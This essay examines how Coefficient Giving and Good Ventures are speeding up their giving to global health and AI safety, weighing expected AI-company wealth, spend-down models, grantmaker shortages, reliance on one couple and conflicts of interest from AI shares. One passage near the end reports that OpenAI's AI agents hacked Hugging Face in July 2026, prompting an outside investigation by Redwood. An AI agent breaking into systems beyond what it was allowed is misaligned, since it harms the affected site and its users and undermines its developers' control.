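In July 2026 Coefficient Giving ranked its reasons for giving faster. The first was that it expected much more money to be available later, from both Good Ventures and other donors. Grants made in the same year compete for the same opportunities, so funders in a field do the most good when their combined spending is even over time. By this reasoning, donors who have cash now should give early to balance those who will have it later.

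If funding for global health tripled by 2030, the next dollar would then do about 34% less good than it does today, according to the 2022 estimate. A dollar invested for four years at 5% would grow by about 22%, but it would still do about 20% less good than a dollar given now.

Most of the expected money comes from AI companies. Pollard reported that Anthropic's seven co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the offering price, and that many employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe has estimated that AI wealth could add at least $37 billion a year to philanthropy. She assumed that donors will pay out 10% a year of about $370 billion, according to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI's rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* (2026).

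Charities also need time to hire people, expand into new regions and write larger plans before they can use that much money. In August 2026 Coefficient Giving (2026) announced its largest grant ever, $276 million for malaria nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, of which Good Ventures paid $212 million and GiveWell the rest. The grant will buy about 90 million nets for distribution between 2027 and 2029. Without it, 10 of the country's 26 provinces would have had no funding for their net campaigns. GiveWell estimates that it will prevent about 67,000 deaths, or one for roughly every $4,100. In September Coefficient Giving also offered up to $50 million or more each to start or expand specialized funds, and said it would favor those that could later absorb at least $100 million from other donors.

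AI progress was a secondary reason. Transformative AI would change the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. If people manage it safely, it could make the world so rich that far fewer people need help, and money saved for global health would then do less good. Someone who thinks this is likely soon should spend a fixed health budget faster. But transformative AI would probably also raise the value of a fortune invested in technology companies, so a donor who waited might have much more to give. Coefficient Giving called the implications for its health work "more nuanced". The two leaders behind the decision, Alexander Berger and Otis Reid, disagree about when such AI will arrive.

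In July, Coefficient Giving listed the couple's own wish to give faster third among its reasons, and wrote that it was deferring to this wish more because it expected more money later. In November, Reid described the same wish as the primary driver, and presented the expected money and the charities' need to grow as reasons why it made sense. If the expected money doesn't come, most of the July case for speed disappears, but most of the acceleration could continue if the couple simply want to give faster.

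### A bet on volatile assets

In its July announcement, Coefficient Giving described the extra money as "a one-off surge rather than a new steady state" and acknowledged that the funding it was based on might never appear. Its expectations had changed within months because they depended on "some extremely volatile assets". Anthropic is the obvious example, as its value rose from $380 billion in February to $965 billion by June, when Fortune (2026) reported that it had filed for a listing.

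Coefficient Giving's *We're Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026) broke the expected funding into three factors that are multiplied together: the value of the assets, the share that will soon go to philanthropy, and the share of that philanthropy that will go to global health and wellbeing. If all three were half what Coefficient Giving expects, the field would get an eighth of the money, or eight times as much if all three were double. Coefficient Giving thought a much larger sum was as likely as a low one or nothing, and preferred to act now and correct course later.

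Giving faster is the better choice only if the AI money is fairly likely to arrive, though it doesn't have to be certain. In the example where funding triples by 2030, if the tripling never happens and nothing else changes, a dollar invested now does 22% more good in 2030 than a dollar given today. On those numbers, giving now is better only if the chance of a tripling is at least a little over half. If opportunities also get 2% worse every year for other reasons, a chance of about a third is enough.

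AI stocks fell in the autumn of 2026. On November 5 the Nasdaq index dropped 5.5%, to about 12% below its October record, according to TNW's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026). The index was slightly lower still on December 4, Xinhua (2026) reported in *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens*. Coefficient Giving announced the extra $3.5 billion between those two dates, so the fall had not deterred the couple.

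It was a mild test, though, compared with the 40% fall in the couple's assets in 2022. Anthropic's shares ended their first week above the offer price. If a fortune of $20 billion now fell by 40%, the $3.5 billion promised for 2027 and 2028 would rise from 17.5% of the fortune to 29%. The same fall would probably shrink the fortunes of the AI donors who are supposed to take over, because they hold the same kind of assets. Charities that had hired staff and expanded would then lose two sources of money at the same time.

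That would hurt, but most of the money would still have done a lot of good, such as protecting the children who slept under the nets. If the bar later returned to 2,000x, the weakest grants made during the surge would have done about half as much good per dollar as the grants Good Ventures could have made by waiting, and the gap would have been smaller for the better ones.

### What they have given and what remains

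Moskovitz and Tuna have given away more than $5 billion through Good Ventures, Stanford PACS reported in 2026. Coefficient Giving's total is larger. In September 2026, TNW put it at about $7 billion since 2014, and in November Pollard put it at more than $8 billion. Other donors supplied about $100 million in 2024 and a little over $200 million in 2025, so they probably don't account for most of the difference. The larger totals probably include recent grants that Good Ventures has approved but not yet paid.

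Coacci's November 2025 figure of $20 billion is still the best estimate of the couple's remaining fortune. It is unclear whether that figure included the Anthropic stake, which could add $2 billion or much more. The couple have since given away at least several hundred million dollars.

The new commitments are hard to reconcile with a fortune of that size. Berger expected Coefficient Giving to give $2 billion in 2026, about half of it outside GiveWell's recommendations. If the amount outside GiveWell's recommendations stays the same in 2027, and the malaria money is split evenly between the two years, the total for 2027 will be about $3.5 billion. Perhaps $3 billion of that would come from Good Ventures. If the couple gave that much every year and earned a 5% return, $20 billion would last about eight years, and they would need about $51 billion to continue for 40 years. Either they will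 slow down again after 2028, or they expect to have far more than $20 billion to give.

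## What the plan means for AI safety funding

In 2016, AI was a reason for Moskovitz and Tuna to save their money. Karnofsky thought there was at least a 10% chance that someone would develop transformative AI within twenty years. He considered reducing its risks an outstanding cause, but he had seen few grants worth making. He argued that the last dollar they gave away could do a lot of good, partly because such AI might later look imminent and the work might then need billions. In the meantime, his staff tried to build a field that could one day use that much money.

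AI safety now takes a large share of what the couple's advisers give away. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that the organization committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expected to pass $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

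Its largest AI safety grant ever was $160 million for Resolution, a new organization led by Geoffrey Irving that works on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. Its grantmakers also recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which studies how to keep untrustworthy AI systems under control, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. Because grants like these run for several years, grantees will spend much of the $1 billion after 2026.

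Coefficient Giving sped up its grantmaking partly by removing checks. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. Twelve days after first talking to Jacob Tsimerman, a winner of the Fields Medal in mathematics, the staff approved $10 million to help him set up an institute for mathematicians working on AI safety. Fewer checks probably mean more bad grants, which is worth accepting only if delay does serious harm.

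### The cost of arriving too late

A safety grant has to pay for work that people can finish before it matters. Suppose that each year carries a chance p that the grant will come too late, and that saved money earns 5%. A dollar held for t years then does

(1.05 × (1 − p))^t

times as much expected good as a dollar given today. Holding it is worthwhile only while p is below 1 − 1/1.05, or about 4.8%. If p is 10%, a dollar held for five years is worth about 75 cents.

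By this rule, Karnofsky was right to save. A 10% chance of transformative AI over twenty years is about 0.5% a year, so a dollar held from 2016 to 2026 would have been worth about $1.55. The break-even rate of 4.8% a year means even odds of such AI within about 14 years. Someone who thinks the odds are even within five years puts the chance at about 13% a year and should give quickly. The head of Coefficient Giving's AI safety work wrote that transformative AI might arrive within the next few years, but gave no probability.

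The answer also depends on what the money earns. Good Ventures' assets recently grew by about 22% a year, and at a 20% return the break-even p is nearly 17%. If the money comes too late for AI safety, the couple could still spend it on malaria nets. If it did half as much good that way, the break-even p at a 5% return would double to 9.5%.

The rule leaves out diminishing returns, which favor spreading grants over several years, and what funders might learn by waiting. It also assumes that somebody is available to give the money away. Favaloro, who made technical safety grants at Open Philanthropy, wrote that a shortage of grantmakers had held back its spending, though he was also surprised by how few excellent projects were ready for funding. Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, estimated that only 30 to 60 people in the world do this job. If they direct $1 billion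 a year, each is responsible for $17 million to $33 million. According to 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety*, much of the new money might take years to reach projects for this reason. (Coefficient Giving is the main funder of 80,000 Hours.)

Coefficient Giving named staff time as its main constraint, so it can't simply give at the speed a formula recommends. Hiring a good grantmaker may speed up its giving more than any decision about the discount rate. But it also considers money today worth more to organizations than money in two years, because they need time to grow.

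### A model of the spending schedule

Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, tried to include more of these factors. They wrote about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a concept close to transformative AI, and imagined a single funder who controls all the money for AI safety and wants to maximize the chance that things go well. In its simplest form, their model has three equations:

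M′ = rM − x

R′ = x^η

U = ∫ p(t) / (1 + e^(−l(R(t) − R₀))) dt

M is the funder's money, which grows at a rate r and shrinks with yearly spending x. R is the stock of safety research. The exponent η is below 1, so doubling the spending less than doubles the progress. U is the chance of success averaged over the years t in which AGI might arrive, with each year weighted by its probability p(t). As research accumulates, the chance of success rises along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again.

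The full model adds "influence" over how companies develop AI, which becomes more expensive as other groups compete for it. Cook and Corlouer started the funder with $4 billion, growing at 20% a year at first and 8.5% eventually. They also discounted later success by 2% a year, for the risk that some other catastrophe would make the work useless. Averaged over 2022 to 2030, the best yearly spending came out roughly as follows, as a share of the funder's capital:

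| Difficulty of making AGI safe | Median arrival 2030 | Median arrival 2040 | Median arrival 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 8% | 5% to 6.5% |

Funders at the time were spending at most 3%. The hard cases vary the most because of the S-shaped curve. If AGI is far off, a funder can save until it has enough money to reach the steep part of the curve, but if AGI is close there is no time to save. Spending too slowly also reduces the chance of success much more when AGI is close. Compared with steadily spending 4% a year, the best schedule raised the chance of success by 39% in the medium case for 2030, and by less than 2% in the hard case for 2050.

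These percentages rest on very rough guesses. The model has about 40 adjustable inputs, and Cook wrote that he had spent at least five minutes thinking about each, "sometimes no more". He set η for research at 0.3. On that guess, Coefficient Giving's near tripling of its commitments between 2025 and 2026 would produce only about 37% more research progress, if all the money went to research and grantees spent it at once.

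The assumption about growth proved wrong less than three weeks after the model came out, when Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed. Cook had counted $32.3 billion of wealth in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, and $17 billion of it belonged to Bankman-Fried. Cook and Corlouer had at least tested lower growth rates, which reduced the best spending rate but left it above the rate at which funders were spending.

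A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* thought the 2% discount rate was far too high if it covered only catastrophes unrelated to AI. The commenter also noted that spending peaked after the most likely year for AGI, and asked whether this was absurd enough to reject the model. It probably isn't, because Cook and Corlouer used a distribution with a long right tail, which puts more than half the probability after the most likely year, and the funder's capital grows in the meantime.

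*How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* uses a simpler model and finds a much lower spending rate. The best rate stays below 5% a year even if AGI is likely to come early, partly because money left over at the end still has value in the model. It concludes that short timelines call for faster spending if the model is correct, but says that the model is not correct.

Donors may also have reason to keep a reserve until the last moment. *How Philanthropy Might Help Us Reach Better Futures* (2026), by Will MacAskill and Mia Taylor of Forethought, discusses why donors might spend on AI labor during an intelligence explosion, a period when AI rapidly speeds up its own development. A donor who had already spent everything couldn't do this. Cook and Corlouer considered a similar case, in which a "fire alarm" tells the funder that AGI is near. When they let the funder spend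 10% of its money in the final six months, the chance of success rose by 36%. But the best spending rate before the alarm rose too, so expecting a warning isn't a reason to hoard money.

Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, modeled the related question of how an AI company should divide its computing power between safety research, other research and customers. In the baseline case, a company that takes the power from customers does best to put more of it into safety early on, and the resulting knowledge reduces later risk. In the model, this cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51% in a pessimistic case and from 25% to 14% in a milder one. Grants buy safety less directly, but starting early should also help when they fund research whose results last.

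Together, the models support giving faster than Open Philanthropy did in 2022 if transformative AI is likely within about a decade. They don't show whether $1 billion a year is too much or too little. That sum is 5% of a $20 billion fortune, but it would be 20% of the money meant for AI safety if the couple wanted only $5 billion to go to that cause.

### If transformative AI comes late

If the couple spend quickly and transformative AI doesn't arrive until 2045, they would have less money left, but the people they had trained and the organizations they had started could still be working. Some types of earlier work would stay useful longer than others. Cook guessed that research loses about 3% of its value a year, while influence loses about half its value every 2.8 years. At those rates, research would keep about three-quarters of its value after ten years, and influence only 8%. He also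 guessed that as little as 1% of research on the language models of 2022 might still be useful in 2050, so three-quarters could be optimistic.

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* gives building a safety community in China as an example of work that is useful mainly if AI comes late. Such work takes a long time, so funders can't wait to start it until they know AI is late. One team at Coefficient Giving plans for AI arriving within a few years, while the other teams work by theme and hedge across a range of dates. This division is sensible, though long-term projects may be neglected if staff time is short and every year feels urgent.

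Keeping the field at its present size would be expensive. With a 5% return, a donor would need $12.5 billion to provide $1 billion a year for twenty years, and $20 billion to provide it forever. The couple's whole fortune is estimated at $20 billion, and they have also promised billions to global health. If AI comes late, they can't pay for both at the current pace unless their assets grow a great deal.

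### Depending on one couple

The field depends on Moskovitz and Tuna's attention as well as their money. In June 2024, Good Ventures announced that it was leaving several smaller areas within its causes and by default would not enter new ones in the near term. The areas it left accounted for less than 5% of its yearly grants, or under about $28 million based on its 2024 giving, and less than 10% of any one focus area. It wrote that expanding toward a spend-down rate had "stretched us too thin", because its leaders needed time to engage with each new area. It said that the decision was its own, not Open Philanthropy's, and that it was probably leaving significant opportunities unfunded, which it hoped other donors would take up.

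The areas Good Ventures didn't plan to fund included research on digital minds, which asks whether AI systems could deserve moral consideration. Open Philanthropy's staff had wanted to explore this. Open Philanthropy apologized to the grantees who had lost support and warned that relying heavily on one funder was a structural risk, especially in work on global catastrophic risks.

Moskovitz told critics online that every cause took some of his energy, and that he found it much harder to spend that energy where he lacked conviction. He accepted the anxiety that came with political work he believed in. But he had thought about insect welfare for a long time without being sure it was better than helping chickens, cows or pigs, and he preferred to let someone who felt strongly about it take charge. He also wanted more donors in these fields. He felt this was happening when FTX arrived, and its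 collapse left him fixated on the need for more.

Donors are entitled to stop funding things they don't believe in, and Moskovitz explained himself more than most billionaires would. But his reasons show why depending on one donor is risky. Work can lose its funding because one person is tired of defending it, even if Good Ventures has plenty of money and the advisers think the work is good. Moskovitz also accepted that his decisions seemed to have made some people around Open Philanthropy more cautious about what they said or did, which he hadn't intended.

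Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, complained that Open Philanthropy had discouraged him from trying to bring in other donors and had declined to fund his attempts. Moskovitz said he was sorry to hear this and accepted a good deal of responsibility for the lost time. In 2026 he was among the first funders of Habryka's new grantmaking program, Lightcone Commons.

Good Ventures partly reversed course in October 2025, after sixteen months, a long wait for a group that had lost its funding in 2024. It was again open to supporting work on digital minds, and would consider, case by case, a wider range of grants in right-of-center AI policy and a few smaller areas. Open Philanthropy didn't consider this a huge change, because by then it could take more proposals to other donors.

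### Who could take over

The field already depends less on the couple than it did. By rough public estimates, Coefficient Giving supplied about $400 million of the $550 million that the main AI safety funders gave in 2025, or a little over 70%. (Coefficient Giving's own figure, which uses a slightly narrower definition, is $351 million.) For 2026, the estimates are about $1 billion out of $1.8 billion, or 56%. Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, may direct around $350 million, up from $60 million, and the OpenAI Foundation may give $250 million after giving nothing in 2025. If these forecasts are right, the field could lose all of Coefficient Giving's funding in 2026 and still have more money than it had in 2025.

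A sudden loss of funding would still hurt. In Cook and Corlouer's model, halving the funder's starting money lowered the chance of success from about 32% to 22%, and cutting it to a tenth lowered the chance to 9%. The actual harm would probably be greater than the model implies, because organizations that had just expanded would have to lay people off.

New AI wealth could easily replace the couple's money if its owners chose to give it. Less than 1% a year of the $112 billion that Anthropic's co-founders have pledged would match Coefficient Giving's $1 billion. But Rob Reich, a political theorist at Stanford, pointed out in Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* that wealthy people have tended to give only 1% or 1.5% a year. To replace Coefficient Giving, about 60% of the founders' donations would have to go to AI safety if they gave 1.5% a year, or 9% if they gave the 10%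 that optimists assume.

Reich worried most about donor-advised funds, which give donors an immediate tax deduction but set no deadline for giving the money to charity. Berger replied that such funds pay out around 20% a year on average. Reich answered that, despite this average, some people leave the money there for a lifetime. Both can be right, and for AI safety it matters whether the new millionaires give their money away or leave it in their funds.

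The largest new institutions may not fund much independent safety work either. Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, reported that Anthropic will put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund, which would be worth $75 billion at its listing valuation. But the company plans to keep much of its public-benefit work, including AI safety research, in-house and use the fund for other kinds of giving. The OpenAI Foundation owns 26% of OpenAI, a stake worth about $130 billion, but AI safety is only one of the foundation's interests. Berger expects new donors as a whole to follow organizations like his well under half the time.

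Governments don't look ready to fill the gap. In *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026), Berger said that organizations such as Redwood clearly wouldn't exist without philanthropy, and that government AI safety institutes have struggled to keep staff.

*Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?* also favors giving before the new money arrives, but lists ways this could go wrong: Anthropic could fail, its employees might have to wait a long time to sell their shares, or they might want to fund different things. Anthropic has since gone public, so the first two risks have shrunk, but the third remains. *we need unhobbled donors* predicts that the money will come slowly and unevenly, so small donors could start neglected projects before the large funders arrive. Moskovitz and Tuna can't count on later donors to keep funding everything they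 have started.

### Paying for safety with AI shares

Nearly all of these possible successors own shares in AI companies. Moskovitz and Tuna's nonprofit, which received their Anthropic stake, may own some too. Such shares are a natural hedge because they should gain most when AI advances quickly, which is also when safety work is most urgent.

Suppose that fast and slow AI progress are equally likely. A dollar in AI shares becomes $1.80 if progress is fast and $0.30 if it is slow, while a dollar in safer assets becomes $1.05 either way. The average return is the same. If a dollar spent on safety does twice as much good in the fast case, the money from the AI shares is expected to do 24% more good.

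This advantage can reverse when many donors hold the same shares. In the fast case, they would all be rich at once and would compete for the same few researchers and grantmakers. If an extra dollar did only half as much good in that case as in the slow case, the AI shares would do 24% less good than the safer assets. A donor who held different assets from the others would be more useful to the field.

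The hedge also fails if AI shares crash while AI keeps advancing. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) asked how likely the leading AI companies were to lose around 80% of their value within two years. One person he consulted reported an estimate of 10% from Claude, which is made by Anthropic, one of those companies. That person would have guessed higher. Chen suspected that Moskovitz and others had wealth heavily exposed to AI. Someone replied that this might be fine, because safety funding would be worth much less after such a crash. That is true if the crash happens because AI has stalled, but not if, for example, a government shuts down Anthropic in favor of a rival's system, a possibility Chen raised.

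The other objection is about independence. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and OpenAI brought in Redwood as one of two outside groups to investigate. Stan (2026) argued in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that outside scrutiny of leading AI companies was becoming "a derivative" of their valuations, so the budget for it would fall if their shares did. Some people in the field also worry that groups will stop advocating a pause in AI development to avoid annoying donors who own AI shares, or that the public will see the groups as lobbyists for Anthropic's shareholders.

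Redwood's investigation is encouraging, but it doesn't resolve this worry, because OpenAI is Anthropic's competitor. A better test would be a damaging report on Anthropic by a group funded mainly by Anthropic money. Berger told Smith that Coefficient Giving is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation". Its promise to give future AI equity to the Against Malaria Foundation removes one conflict of interest, though its donors may still own AI shares.

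Refusing all AI money would be a poor solution because it would make the field even more dependent on Moskovitz and Tuna, whose own wealth is tied to technology companies. Donors could reduce the problem by selling some of their shares early and committing the proceeds for several years, so that a group's budget didn't depend on the share price or on what it had just published. Grants like those to Redwood and Epoch already work this way to some extent, but they run for only two or three years.
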